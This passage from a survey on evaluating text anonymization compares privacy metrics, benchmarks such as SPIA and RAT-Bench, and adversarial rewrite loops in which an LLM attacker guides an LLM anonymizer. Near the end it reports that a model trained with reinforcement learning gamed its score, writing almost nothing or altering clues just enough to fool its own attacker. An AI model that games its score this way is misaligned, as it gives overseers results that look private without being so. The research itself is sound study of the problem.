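If p is 0.6 and b is 0.5, the score is 0.2, which means that with the text the attacker gets a fifth of the way from its blind guess to certainty. Duong and colleagues count negative scores as zero.

The baseline needs as much care as the attack. If 80% of the writers are men, always answering "male" is right 80% of the time, so an attack with 60% accuracy does worse than that. But a model with no text to go on won't necessarily give the most common answer. In Duong and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-mini's blind guesses about sex depended largely on which option came first, so they averaged over different orders. On medical texts, the average baseline also rose from 0.49 to 0.54 when the question used the text's own description of the person instead of "Subject A". A baseline that is too low makes leakage look too high, so a tester who knows how common each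 value is should also calculate the success rate of always guessing the most common one.

A baseline can also favour one sanitizer. Using a blank text as the baseline, Duong and colleagues found that replacing clues with neutral words leaked less than redacting them. The ranking reversed when the baseline was instead a document with every clue on a fixed list masked. The reversal meant little, because this document was identical to the redacted version for 1,009 of the 1,249 medical texts, so they were mostly comparing redaction with itself. When they deleted the clues instead of masking them, the baseline matched neither method and the original ranking on the leakage score returned.

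### How the verdict changes when the text does not

These checks were part of a wider audit in which Duong and colleagues kept the sanitized texts fixed and changed how they questioned the attacker and scored its answers. They used 1,249 medical exam vignettes, 144 court judgments and 281 synthetic social-media posts, and compared up to eight versions of each. For each pair of versions, they concluded either that one leaked less or that there was no clear difference.

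| What they changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| The attacker's model family | 124 of 504 (25%) |
| Letting scores fall below zero | 11 of 84 (13%) |
| The order of the answer options | 13 of 252 (5%) |
| Only the random seed of the statistical test | 1% to 4% |

Changing the order of the options had little more effect than the control in the last row. Changing the model family had by far the largest effect and was the only choice in this comparison that reversed a ranking, which happened in the five cases mentioned earlier.

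One reversal was between replacing "he" with "they" and redacting it. On the court judgments, redaction leaked more than replacement when GPT-4o-mini or Qwen was the attacker and less when Llama was, with gaps of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. A tester who finds a gap that small with a single attacker should treat it as a tie.

Whether a sanitizer appears to work can depend on which model is the attacker. Duong and colleagues' own tool clearly reduced leakage about sex in the medical texts with all three model families, but its overall reduction in leakage on the judgments did not hold up with Llama.

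Averaging over attributes can also change which method appears to leak less. On the medical texts, Duong and colleagues found that a language model's rewrite leaked less than their tool when they averaged sex and occupation, but more on sex alone. The occupation figures were hard to interpret because the tags in the text mostly replaced the clinician's job or a word that wasn't a job. Reporting each attribute separately takes no extra work and would expose such problems.

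### When accuracy falls below the baseline

Duong and colleagues demonstrated a more serious flaw in scores that treat wrong guesses as privacy. They compared their sanitizer that swapped "he" and "she" with a version that redacted the same words. On the medical texts, the attacker got the patient's sex right 68% of the time after redaction and 26% of the time after swapping. By accuracy, swapping was much more private. It also had the lowest leakage score of the eight versions, because guesses worse than the baseline count as zero leakage.

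But anyone who reverses every guess on the swapped texts will be right 74% of the time, more often than the attacker was on the redacted texts. When an attribute has two possible values, accuracy well below 50% means the text still carries information about it.

Duong and colleagues detect this with a standard measure called AUC, the probability that the attacker rates a randomly chosen man as more likely to be male than a randomly chosen woman. An AUC of 0.5 means the text doesn't help to tell men from women, and a value far from 0.5 in either direction means that it does. The redacted texts scored 0.74 and the swapped ones 0.18, which is further from 0.5. Ranked by that distance, swapping fell from first place to sixth of eight.

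A sanitizer that chooses false values at random is harder to undo because no fixed rule reverses it. It can still mislead the attacker into wrong guesses, which a score based on accuracy will count as privacy.

In *Sanitization or Deception?*, Paudel, Mandal and colleagues also look at the attacker's confidence to distinguish hiding a personal detail from replacing it with a false one. In their example, someone writes "We've been blessed with our first baby child", which suggests an age of 25 to 30. Removing the reference to a first baby widens the plausible range to 25 to 40 and makes the attacker less sure. Changing the sentence so that the child arrives during the writer's "senior mid-term examination" also hides the true age, but it makes the attacker confident in a false one, about 21.

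They use two measures, each relative to a baseline and on a logarithmic scale:

- empirical average objective leakage = log₂(accuracy ÷ baseline)
- empirical average confidence boost = log₂(average stated confidence ÷ baseline)

They calculate both measures for each topic of conversation and then average over topics. Suppose the baseline is 50%. If accuracy and confidence are both 50% after sanitization, both measures are zero, and the attacker has gained nothing from the text. If accuracy is 25% and confidence is 80%, the measures are −1 and +0.68. The attacker is then usually wrong but confident, which Paudel and colleagues call deception.

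They had three models rewrite comments from SynthPAI, the synthetic Reddit dataset, first to hide an attribute and then to suggest a false value for it. Llama 3.3 was the attacker. These are the results for gender when GPT-4.1 did the rewriting:

| Version | Accuracy measure | Confidence measure |
|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| Rewritten to hide gender | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| Rewritten to mislead | −1.71 | 0.19 |

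The misleading version reduced the attacker's accuracy by far the most, but the confidence column shows that the attacker stayed nearly as confident as it had been with the original comments. When the models were only hiding the attribute, accuracy and confidence both fell for every model and all four attributes. Accidental deception therefore doesn't seem to have been common in these tests, although an average could hide individual cases.

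The baseline is the weak part of this method. Paudel and colleagues show the attacker a description of the topic and use its stated confidence as the baseline, rather than how often its guesses were right. For income, the accuracy measure was −0.57 on the original comments, so the attacker did about a third worse than the baseline even with unsanitized text. Paudel and colleagues suggest that the comments contradicted the attacker's assumptions about the topics. If so, those assumptions were a poor baseline, and measuring how often the topic guesses were right would have been safer. Because the baseline includes the topic, a guess of "female" from a discussion of lipstick, the earlier example, would also count for little as leakage.

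Paudel and colleagues treat deception as a failure because an advertiser or employer may act on the wrong inference, but someone hiding from a stalker might welcome the deception. To let the sanitizer's users decide whether deception counts as a failure, a tester has to report the share of people about whom the attacker was confidently wrong separately from the share about whom it was unsure.

### Protection for everyone in a document

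The scores so far either concern one person per text or pool everyone together. Court judgments and hospital notes often mention several people, and a sanitizer may protect the applicant or patient but expose a relative. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called SPIA to measure this. It contains 144 human rights judgments and 531 short synthetic online texts, 675 documents in total. The answer key lists 7,040 details about 1,712 people.

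The attacker, Claude Sonnet 4.5, first lists the people it can distinguish in the sanitized text. It then guesses up to 15 kinds of detail about each, such as age, nationality and employer. A correct guess scores 1 and an imprecise one, such as California for Los Angeles, scores 0.5. Oh and colleagues calculate two rates from these scores:

- collective protection rate = 1 − (details recovered ÷ details in the original), counted over everyone in the document
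- individual protection rate = the same calculation for each person separately, averaged over people

They work through a document with three people:

| Person | Details in the original | Details recovered | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| B | 2 | 1.5 | 25% |
| C | 3 | 0 | 100% |

The collective rate is 1 − 3.5 ÷ 9, or 61%. The individual rate is the average of 50%, 25% and 100%, or 58%. Person B has few details, so B counts for more in the individual rate than in the collective rate. You can't tell from either rate that only a quarter of B's details stayed private, so it would be useful to also report the lowest rate for any person in each document.

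The collective protection rate was much lower than the span scores. On the judgments, an entity model trained for the task masked every mention of 99.7% of the direct identifiers and 92% of the quasi-identifiers, but the collective protection rate was 33%. The rate was 60% on the short online texts. GPT-4.1, instructed to find and redact personal details, reached 67% on the judgments.

Protecting one person left the others more exposed. Oh and colleagues ran an adversarial anonymization loop, described in the next section, with instructions to protect the applicant. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, the loop protected 47% of the applicants' details but only 36% of details when everyone was counted.

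The 33% is a poor estimate of what the masked judgments leak, because Oh and colleagues do not subtract a text-free baseline. The answer key includes details anyone could guess from general knowledge, such as that a practising lawyer has a college degree. No sanitizer can hide that without hiding that the person is a lawyer. Even untouched text would score roughly 10% for protection rather than zero, because the attacker got only about 91% of the details right on the original texts for the people it found. Both rates also count wrong guesses as protection, so swapping "he" and "she" would raise them.

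The comparisons between sanitizers are more reliable than the absolute figures. When Oh and colleagues repeated the evaluation with two other attackers, the ranking of their 19 combinations of sanitizer and model barely changed. The attackers tested by Duong and colleagues did disagree, but mostly about small differences, whereas the sanitizers in SPIA ranged from 13% to 68% collective protection on the judgments.

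### From correct guesses to the risk of a match

Oh and colleagues point out that their rates give a passport number the same weight as a person's sex. In RAT-Bench, Krčo and colleagues instead score re-identification by how far the correct guesses narrow down the population.

Suppose the attacker has correctly inferred several of the target's attributes and picks one person at random from everyone who has them. That group includes the target. Let n be the population size and p the probability that any other given person also has these attributes. If m others have them, the attacker picks the target with probability 1 ÷ (m + 1), so with two others the chance is one in three.

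The attacker's overall chance is the average of this over every possible m:

chance = sum over m of C(n − 1, m) × pᵐ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ᵐ ÷ (m + 1)

Here C(n − 1, m) is the number of ways to choose m people from the other n − 1. Dividing it by m + 1 gives the same result as dividing C(n, m + 1) by n. With that substitution, the sum becomes 1 ÷ (np) times the probability that at least one of n random people fits, which is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. So:

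chance of a correct match = (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) ÷ (np)

Krčo and colleagues take this measure from Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*. The formula there looks different because it starts from u, the probability that nobody else fits:

chance of a correct match = (1 ÷ n) × (1 − uⁿᐟ⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾) ÷ (1 − u¹ᐟ⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾), where u = (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

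Since u¹ᐟ⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ is just 1 − p, the two formulas are the same.

For a US population of 330 million and attributes that fit one person in 100 million, np is 3.3 and (1 − p)ⁿ is about 0.037. The chance of a correct match is (1 − 0.037) ÷ 3.3, or about 0.29. This is higher than the 0.23 from assuming exactly 3.3 other matches, because sometimes only one or two other people fit, which makes the attacker's chance much better.

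Estimating p is the hard part, because attributes such as age and marital status are related, so their frequencies can't simply be multiplied. Rocher and colleagues used a sample of the population to fit a statistical model of how common each value is and how pairs of attributes vary together. They applied it to William Weld, the governor whose medical records Sweeney found. Based on his ZIP code, birth date and sex, they estimated a 77% chance that Sweeney had the right man. If the records had also shown that he had five children, the chance would have been 99.8%.

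This scoring also reduces the credit for lucky guesses. An attacker who assumes that everyone was born in the United States will usually be right, but the guess hardly narrows the search.

Krčo and colleagues apply the formula under assumptions that may not hold for a real attacker. They calculate the risk only from the attributes that the attacker guessed correctly, but a real attacker doesn't know which guesses are correct, and one wrong attribute can lead to the wrong group of people. The attacker would also need a way to look up everyone who fits, and no public register lists Americans by occupation, education and marital status. These assumptions make the risk look higher than it is. The calculation can also understate the risk, because it leaves out every clue outside the chosen attributes and starts from the whole country, while a neighbour or colleague would start from a much smaller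 group.

### Choosing the pass threshold

Krčo and colleagues count a person as re-identified if the chance of a correct match is above 0.2, which corresponds to their k-anonymity threshold of five. They describe this threshold as fairly lenient and report that 2019 guidance from OCHA, the United Nations office that coordinates humanitarian aid, treats a risk of 5% or lower as acceptable, which is equivalent to at least twenty candidates.

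The table applies both thresholds to a population of 330 million.

| Share of people who fit | Expected number of other matches | Chance of a correct match | Passes at 20% | Passes at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.33 | 85% | No | No |
| 1 in 100 million | 3.3 | 29% | No | No |
| 1 in 50 million | 6.6 | 15% | Yes | No |
| 1 in 10 million | 33 | 3% | Yes | Yes |

OCHA's data-sharing platform, the Humanitarian Data Exchange, is stricter still. According to Pouye and Sahlu, it shares survey data only if the "global risk" of re-identification is under 3%, and it also checks that no individual has a particularly high risk. Another OCHA document, the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Statistical Disclosure Control*, says the acceptable level may vary with context. That seems sensible, because identifying a refugee can do far more harm than identifying a film reviewer.

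Krčo and colleagues apply their 20% threshold to each person and report the share of people above it. The exchange's 3% threshold applies to a whole dataset, which is presumably why the exchange also looks at individual scores.

The exact threshold matters little for comparing tools, but it matters much more for deciding whether a particular text is safe to release. Krčo and colleagues tried a range of thresholds on four tools, and the ranking stayed the same.

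### How RAT-Bench builds its texts

To use the formula, Krčo and colleagues needed texts about people whose attributes occur together as often as they do in reality. They took nine quasi-identifiers from US census survey records: state, sex, date of birth, race, marital status, education, employment status, occupation and citizenship. For each text, they chose five of these at random, then looked for a record for which a match on those five would have a probability above 0.9 of being correct.

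They then invented one direct identifier for the record: a name, social security number, credit card number, phone number, home address or email address. They drew first names from birth statistics for the person's sex and birth year. For home addresses, they used restaurant addresses to avoid exposing anyone's real home.

GPT-4.1 turned each profile into a medical appointment, a chatbot conversation or a meeting transcript. The main test has 100 people, with the details expressed in three ways:

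- **Plainly stated.** The speaker lives "in the state of California".
- **Non-standard.** The speaker has been "in cali" for years, or reads out a phone number with an "euhm" in the middle.
- **Implied.** The speaker usually catches the BART, a train in the San Francisco area, to work.

The implied texts contain no direct identifiers, because a writer cannot hint at details such as a phone number. This partly explains the attacker's low success on these texts before sanitization.

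### Twelve tools compared

The table shows the share of people the attacker re-identified after each tool had processed the text once.

| Tool | Plainly stated | Non-standard | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sanitization | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Azure | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Scrubadub | 37% | 89% | 29% |
| GLiNER | 67% | 71% | 28% |
| UniNER | 41% | 81% | 37% |
| Textwash | 39% | 55% | 32% |
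| GPT-4.1, Anthropic's prompt | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's prompt | 48% | 64% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Anthropic's prompt | 37% | 72% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1, Rescriber prompt | 45% | 76% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Rescriber prompt | 36% | 63% | 25% |
| Average of all twelve tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |

The twelfth tool, TEM, which adds noise to the text, did worst. It left 88% of people re-identifiable on average across the two kinds of stated text and 31% in the implied text. With only 100 people, differences of a few points are probably chance, so the rates above 32% in the last column don't mean that UniNER and Gemini made the text more revealing.

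The tools failed for different reasons on the plain and non-standard texts. When people stated their details plainly, most tools removed the direct identifiers, and the remaining risk came mainly from combinations such as birth date and occupation. When a phone number contained an "euhm", tools such as Presidio and Scrubadub often missed it, and the attacker could read it directly from the text. Language models were less affected by odd formats, but they still missed many identifiers written that way.

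Azure had the lowest rates on both kinds of stated text, partly because it deleted a lot that wasn't sensitive. Krčo and colleagues measured the damage with BLEU, which compares the word sequences in the sanitized and original texts. Azure scored low, while GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's prompt kept much more of the text and did nearly as well on plainly stated details (26% against Azure's 22%). They conclude that language models offer the better trade-off, though they require more computation. That is fair for the plain texts, but on the non-standard ones Azure's advantage was 25 percentage points, and a hospital might reasonably accept some lost words for that. BLEU also doesn't measure whether the deleted words mattered, which depends on what readers need the text for.

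Krčo and colleagues tested an extreme form of deletion on 50 of the profiles. They used the prompt from Clio, an Anthropic system for studying how people use chatbots. The prompt reduces a whole conversation to a summary of at most two sentences. The attacker re-identified only 4% of people from summaries of the stated texts and 1% from summaries of the implied ones. Such a summary may be enough for somebody counting the topics people discuss, but it would be useless to a doctor who needs the appointment notes.

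A simpler improvement is to tell the model what to look for. On the same 50 profiles, adding all fifteen identifiers to Anthropic's prompt for GPT-4.1 cut re-identification from 30% to 14% for plainly stated details and from 56% to 42% for non-standard ones. It made almost no difference for implied details, where the rate went from 18% to 16%. The gain also depends on knowing the list in advance, and a hospital may not have that knowledge even though a benchmark designer does.

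More details in a text also give a sanitizer more chances to miss one. Even TEM left only 33% of people exposed when the text contained a single plainly stated direct identifier, but it left 94% exposed when there were five. Quasi-identifiers alone can be enough to identify someone. When the texts contained nine of them and no direct identifiers, Presidio left 60% of people re-identifiable.

Language matters too, at least for tools that depend on an entity model. On plainly stated details, Presidio's rate was 48% in English, 88% in Spanish and 86% in Chinese, even though Krčo and colleagues had switched it to entity models for those languages. Azure and GPT-4.1 each did about as well in all three languages.

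## Adversarial anonymization: rewriting text until the attacker fails

The tests described so far run the attacker after the sanitizer has finished. Adversarial anonymization makes an attacker part of the sanitizer. One model attacks the text, another rewrites it to defeat the attack, and the two steps repeat. The sanitizer can then remove clues that nobody thought to list in advance, such as the mention of the Berlin Wall in Ruth Calder's message.

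### Masking words until the right person drops down the ranking

Morris, Chiu and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Text Deidentification*, built a forerunner that masks words instead of rewriting them. They used the opening text of Wikipedia biographies, each paired with its infobox, the table of facts beside the article. They trained a model to match biographies to infoboxes even when many of the words were masked, and gave it 728,321 infoboxes to choose from. The sanitizer then repeats three steps:

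1. For each remaining word, calculate how far masking it would lower the model's probability for the right person.
2. Mask the word that lowers it most.
3. Stop if the right person is no longer among the model's top K candidates.

The stopping rule depends on the right person's rank, not on the model's confidence. With K set to eight, the sanitizer stops once the model ranks at least eight other people above the right one. Morris and colleagues based this rule on k-anonymity, but it is weaker because the other candidates don't have to share the person's details, and another model may still rank the right person first.

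They therefore scored 1,000 masked biographies with four other attackers, counting a person as identified if any of the four succeeded.

| What the sanitizer masked | Words masked | People identified |
|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 27% | 80% |
| Every word that also appears in the infobox | 32% | 32% |
| Infobox words, then the rarest words | 67% | 5% |
| Words chosen by attacking the text | 36% | 4% |

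Using an attacker to choose which words to mask roughly halved the masking needed to reduce identification to about 5%. Some of the chosen words were ones a named-entity scrubber would normally leave in. In a female fencer's biography, the sanitizer masked "She" and "women's", after which the model's top candidate was a male fencer.

The method needs a profile of facts about each person, which many data holders don't have. The masks also reveal a little information. Morris and colleagues point out that three masks in a row in place of an ice hockey team's name narrow the team to one of the 11 of 32 National Hockey League teams with three-word names. A text with a third of its words missing is also unpleasant to read.

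### The loop

Staab and colleagues replaced the specially trained model with ready-made language models, and masking with rewriting. The user supplies a text, t₀, and a list of attributes to hide. Each round i, starting from zero, then goes as follows:

1. **Attack.** The inference model reads the current text tᵢ and tries to infer the listed attributes, giving its reasoning. Its inferences are Aᵢ.
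2. **Check.** If Aᵢ is empty, or the loop has used up its rounds, stop and return tᵢ.
3. **Rewrite.** The anonymizer reads tᵢ and Aᵢ, changes the passages that the attacker relied on, and produces tᵢ₊₁.

Neither model sees earlier versions, so the attacker has only what a reader of the current text would have.

Here is how the loop might treat the ferry comment from the section on attribute inference, if the writer wants to hide her age, location and occupation:

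| Version | Text | What the attacker infers |
|---|---|---|
| t₀ | Took the early ferry home with two dogs and a very cross ram. Forty lambings in a fortnight! I could do that at 25, but not now, with my eldest sitting her Highers. | A Scottish island (ferry, Highers); about 45 (a child of 16 or 17); farmer or vet (forty lambings) |
| t₁ | Took the early ferry home with two dogs and a very cross ram. So many lambings in a fortnight! I could do that when I was younger, but not now, with my eldest sitting her exams. | An island with sheep, perhaps in Scotland or New Zealand; forties; farmer or vet |
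| t₂ | Travelled home early with two dogs and a very cross animal. Such a busy fortnight! I could do that when I was younger, but not now, with children at school. | Thirties or forties; works with animals |
| t₃ | Travelled home early, worn out. Such a busy fortnight! I used to find this easier. | Nothing specific |

The first rewrite removes the obvious clues, so the attacker relies more on weaker ones. By the third rewrite, the comment is fairly safe but has little left that is worth posting.

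The check in step 2 is hard because the standard attack prompt requires guesses even when the text contains no evidence, so somebody has to decide which guesses count. The loop could stop when the attacker's first guess is wrong, but a wrong guess can be bad luck. In one of Staab and colleagues' synthetic examples, a 45-year-old reminisces about school fashions of the 1980s. The attacker's first guesses at the writer's age were 43 on the original and 38, 42 and 28 on the three rewrites. With the usual five-year margin, only 43 and 42 are correct. A loop that stopped at the first wrong guess would have returned the first rewrite, which still mentioned shoulder pads and neon windbreakers.

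### Results on Reddit profiles

Staab and colleagues tested the loop on 426 of the real Reddit profiles they had used to study attribute inference, leaving out the longest. GPT-4 was the anonymizer and the attacker in the loop, and also the final attacker. It correctly inferred 86.7% of the labelled attributes from the original comments, 66.3% after Azure's scrubber had masked them, 45.3% after three rounds of the loop, and 41.6% after five.

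These results are for models from 2023 and 2024. A current model would probably infer more from the same rewritten comments, but it would also be a better anonymizer. Among the five sizes of Qwen model compared, each balanced privacy and utility better than the next smaller one.

The remaining 41.6% also overstates what the text leaked, because Staab and colleagues did not subtract a text-free baseline.

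The location labels suggest that the loop removes the most dangerous details first:

| Treatment | Country | State | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 59.2% | 14.3% | 24.6% |
| Loop, one round | 61.8% | 9.5% | 6.8% |
| Loop, two rounds | 46.1% | 0% | 4.1% |
| Loop, three rounds | 46.1% | 0% | 1.3% |

After three rounds, the attacker could almost never name the city, but it still identified nearly half of the countries. Spelling, slang and choice of topic can all point to a country, and removing them would change most of the comment.

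To test whether the attacker's feedback mattered, the researchers also had GPT-4 anonymize the comments repeatedly without seeing the attacker's inferences. Five rounds of this protected the writers less than two rounds of the full loop, and did more damage to the text. After five rounds of each, the final attacker was about 10 percentage points more accurate on the comments anonymized without feedback. So feedback about which clues gave the writer away improves the anonymization, as do repeated attempts.

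**Utility.** The utility score averaged three measures: GPT-4's rating of readability, its rating of how well the meaning was preserved, and ROUGE, which counts the words a rewrite shares with the original. Azure scored 0.76 out of 1, and the loop still scored higher after five rounds. Azure scored higher on ROUGE alone because it changes little of the text.

Fifty people then rated 200 sanitized versions of synthetic comments, half from Azure and half from the first three rounds of the loop. On a scale from 0 to 1, the loop's texts scored 0.89 for readability and 0.73 for preserved meaning, while Azure's scored 0.38 and 0.47. Raters would have used 93% of the loop's texts as replacements in an online conversation, compared with 37% of Azure's.

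Much of that difference comes from the asterisks Azure substituted for the details. Text with realistic substitutes would have read far better. The comparison between rounds is more informative. Extra rounds removed more of the original meaning, and the meaning score fell from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three.

### Telling the loop what to keep

The anonymizer in this loop knows what to hide, but nobody tells it what the reader needs. Yang, Zhu and Gurevych (2024), in *Robust Utility-Preserving Text Anonymization Based on Large Language Models*, added a second judge for this purpose. Their tool, RUPTA, has three parts:

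- A privacy judge makes K guesses at the hidden information. The text scores 1 if the first guess is right, 2 if the second is, and so on, up to K + 1 if none is.
- A utility judge rates how well the text still supports a label that the reader needs, such as the person's occupation.
- An optimizer rewrites the text, using the earlier versions and their scores.

Privacy always takes priority. Version a is better than version b if

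privacy(a) > privacy(b), or privacy(a) = privacy(b) and utility(a) > utility(b)

The optimizer's instructions are only to hide more until the privacy score reaches K + 1, and then to restore useful detail without lowering that score. A larger K gives stricter protection.

Yang and colleagues compared RUPTA with Staab and colleagues' loop, using GPT-4 in both. They measured utility by how often a separate classifier could still identify people's occupations.

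| Treatment | Biographies: attack succeeds | Biographies: occupation correct | Reddit: attack succeeds | Reddit: occupation correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.6% | 49.8% | 58.5% |
| Azure | 78.2% | 92.5% | 45.9% | 57.0% |
| Original loop | 52.9% | 92.0% | 35.4% | 21.3% |
| RUPTA | 52.7% | 96.0% | 35.8% | 35.8% |

RUPTA protected people about as well as the original loop and kept more information about their occupations, especially on Reddit. Even there, its rewriting reduced the classifier's accuracy by over a third. Half of the people in the biographies remained identifiable, probably because they were celebrities, whom a language model may recognize from very little information.

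A utility judge helps only if the useful detail is safe to keep. Ruth Calder's occupation is half of what identifies her, so if RUPTA were set to preserve it, the text would be harder to get past the privacy judge. RUPTA also needs the correct answers for both judges. A hospital knows who its patients are, but someone anonymizing strangers' comments usually doesn't know who wrote them.

### Vague but true replacements

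Readers of court judgments and medical records need the sanitized text to remain true. *Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks* uses an attacker to decide how vague each replacement has to be. Its tool, INTACT, starts from details that someone has already marked. For each detail, a language model proposes the five replacements described earlier, then tries to guess the original from each. In the paper's example, the replacements for "Catholic" start with "Christian" and end with "Believer in a particular faith".

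INTACT keeps the most specific suggestion that survives the attack, which in the example is "Monotheist". If none survives, it uses a category tag. Names and case numbers always get a tag. On the human rights judgments, the most specific suggestion survived for 53% of the details.

A reviewer checked a sample of 600 details and rated 93% of INTACT's replacements truthful, compared with 20% of the substitutes that GPT-3.5 invented through Presidio. Truthful replacements help anyone who wants to study the cases afterwards, and here they added little privacy risk. A classifier's success rate at matching the court judgments to people was less than one percentage point higher with INTACT's replacements than with the marked details deleted.

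The method is slow, however. Generating the suggestions for 127 judgments took about three hours on one graphics card, and the attacks took 15 to 20 times as long. Some suggestions also failed to generalize. The five for "unemployed" included "Jobless" and "Out of work". Because INTACT changes only what somebody has marked, it would leave an unmarked clue such as the Berlin Wall in place.

### Writing in a false attribute

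*IncogniText* (Frikha, Walha et al., 2024) gives up truthfulness for more privacy. Its anonymizer receives a false value for the attribute, chosen by the user or at random, and rewrites the text as if its author had that value. If the false occupation is "office worker", it might turn the ferry comment into one about forty invoices and a cross colleague. The loop stops as soon as the attacker guesses wrong.

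They tested the method on 525 synthetic conversations, adding one change at a time to their own version of the original loop. A language model scored utility, with 100 meaning no loss.

| Version | Attacker's accuracy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| No sanitization | 71.2% | 100 |
| Original loop | 43.2% | 98.8 |
| Also stop at the first wrong guess | 36.0% | 99.0 |
| Also write in a false value | 9.5% | 92.6 |
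| Also tell the anonymizer the true value | 7.2% | 92.2 |

The false value accounts for most of the improvement in privacy. It also shortens the loop from an average of 1.9 rounds to 1.3. On 196 real Reddit posts and comments, IncogniText lowered the attacker's accuracy from 73.0% to 12.8%, while the original loop lowered it to 40.8%.

The 7.2% figure overstates how well the anonymization works because the same small model, Phi-3-small, did both the rewriting and the final attack. When three other models did the rewriting, Phi-3-small inferred between 13.5% and 15.4% of the attributes. These rates are still very low, which is a warning sign for some attributes.

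Sex is the clearest case. Frikha and colleagues report that the attacker's accuracy fell by at least 90% for every attribute except income, so the attacker was wrong about sex at least nine times in ten. Sex had only two options, so the false value was always the other one. Anyone who knows this can reverse the attacker's guess, as with the sanitizer that swapped "he" and "she".

Frikha and colleagues recognize a related problem for people who post often. If someone's comments suggest a different false age band each time, the band that never appears is the true one. They suggest drawing the value at random from all the options, including the true one. That would also fix the problem with sex, but the attacker would then be right about half the time, which would look much worse in a results table than 7%.

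The method is much better suited to someone posting under a pseudonym, who can read the result before publishing it, than to a hospital releasing patient notes.

### Running the loop on a local model

In its first round, the loop gives the attacking model the original text with every clue intact. If an outside company runs that model, the user has sent the company the information they wanted to hide. Kim, Jeon and Shin (2025) warn in *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* that the provider may keep the text or train on it, and that somebody may intercept it. A Reddit user might accept this risk for a comment they are about to post publicly, but a hospital may have no legal right to send out its notes.

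Running everything on the user's own hardware avoids the problem. Staab and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights anyone can download, came close to GPT-4 as an anonymizer, but a model of that size needs a powerful server. Smaller models run on cheaper machines but are normally worse at both attacking and rewriting, so several groups have trained them for these tasks. Frikha and colleagues, for example, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, small enough for a consumer device, on a larger model's rewrites. The attacker's accuracy was 40.8% with the untrained small model and 18.1% with the trained one.

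**SEAL.** Kim and colleagues trained a small model to do the attacking as well as the rewriting. They first had GPT-4o run the loop on comments from SynthPAI, the synthetic Reddit dataset, and recorded every version, inference and utility rating. Only invented people's comments went to OpenAI. They then trained Llama 3 8B on these records in two stages:

1. The model learned to rewrite a text, to infer the author's attributes and to rate the utility of a rewrite.
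2. It saw pairs of rewrites of the same text and learned to prefer the one that leaked less, provided that its utility was at least as high.

Once trained, the model alternates between attacking and rewriting its own output. It changed "Debugging life like it's faulty code!", which suggests a software developer, to "Figuring things out like they're puzzles to be solved!" Azure left the original sentence unchanged.

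GPT-4 inferred 62.5% of attributes from the original comments of 25 people held out of training. After one, two and three rounds of SEAL, it inferred 39.1%, 30.2% and 26.3%. After one round of the loop with GPT-4o, it inferred 43.4%, though utility was slightly higher than after SEAL's first round (0.947 against 0.931). A small model can therefore compete with the much larger one that taught it, at least on text similar to its training data.

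Kim and colleagues also wrote 500 harder texts that embed the clues in context. GPT-4 inferred 84.6% of attributes from the original versions of these texts and 50.5% after three rounds of anonymization.

**GRASP.** SEAL learns from rewrites that GPT-4o happened to produce. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *GRASP*, keep its first training stage and replace the second with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and learns from a score. For each text, the model writes eight versions. A frozen copy of the model attacks and rates each one, and training makes the better-scoring versions more likely. The score is:

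privacy = 0.7 × (1 − share of attributes guessed with confidence) + 0.3 × (1 − average confidence in those guesses)

score = 0.9 × privacy + 0.1 × utility

Suppose the frozen copy confidently guesses two of eight attributes, with an average confidence of 0.6, and rates utility at 0.8. Privacy is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.645, and the score is 0.66. A version scores −1 if its utility is below 0.55, or if its length is less than half or more than twice that of the original.

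These limits are needed because a model trained on a score will exploit any weakness in it. Without the length limit, the model learned to write almost nothing, because very short text leaks very little. Without the confidence term, most of the eight versions got the same score, so the model had nothing to learn from and stopped hiding information.

A loop that checks guesses against the truth can also teach the model to disguise clues instead of deleting them. When Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh penalized only correct guesses, the model learned to alter clues just enough to mislead its frozen copy. A stronger attacker, GLM-5, still inferred 43.0% of attributes in the harder texts, compared with 37.7% under the full score. The full score penalizes every confident guess, right or wrong, which pushes the model to delete the clue.

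The next table compares GRASP with SEAL and with the original loop run on Claude Haiku 4.5. GLM-5 is the final attacker and utility judge. "Best balance" is the round where the relative fall in inferences minus the utility lost is highest.

| Version | Ordinary comments: inferred | Utility | Harder texts: inferred | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.0% | 1.00 | 78.1% | 1.00 |
| Loop with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5% | 0.88 | 45.4% | 0.88 |
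| SEAL, best balance | 26.2% | 0.79 | 42.0% | 0.80 |
| GRASP, best balance | 26.0% | 0.82 | 37.9% | 0.78 |
| SEAL, most private round | 24.4% | 0.70 | 36.9% | 0.73 |
| GRASP, most private round | 19.5% | 0.68 | 33.2% | 0.71 |

GRASP is a modest improvement on SEAL. At their best balance of privacy and utility, the two protect ordinary comments equally well, and GRASP preserves slightly more utility. GRASP can also protect more than SEAL, but GLM-5 rated the preserved meaning of the rewrites behind the 19.5% figure at only 0.42 out of 1. On the harder texts, the loops run on Claude and on Gemini 2.5 Flash had a marginally better balance than GRASP because they preserved more utility, although they removed less private information. The better choice depends on how much harm an inference would do, which a formula that weighs privacy and utility equally doesn't take into account.

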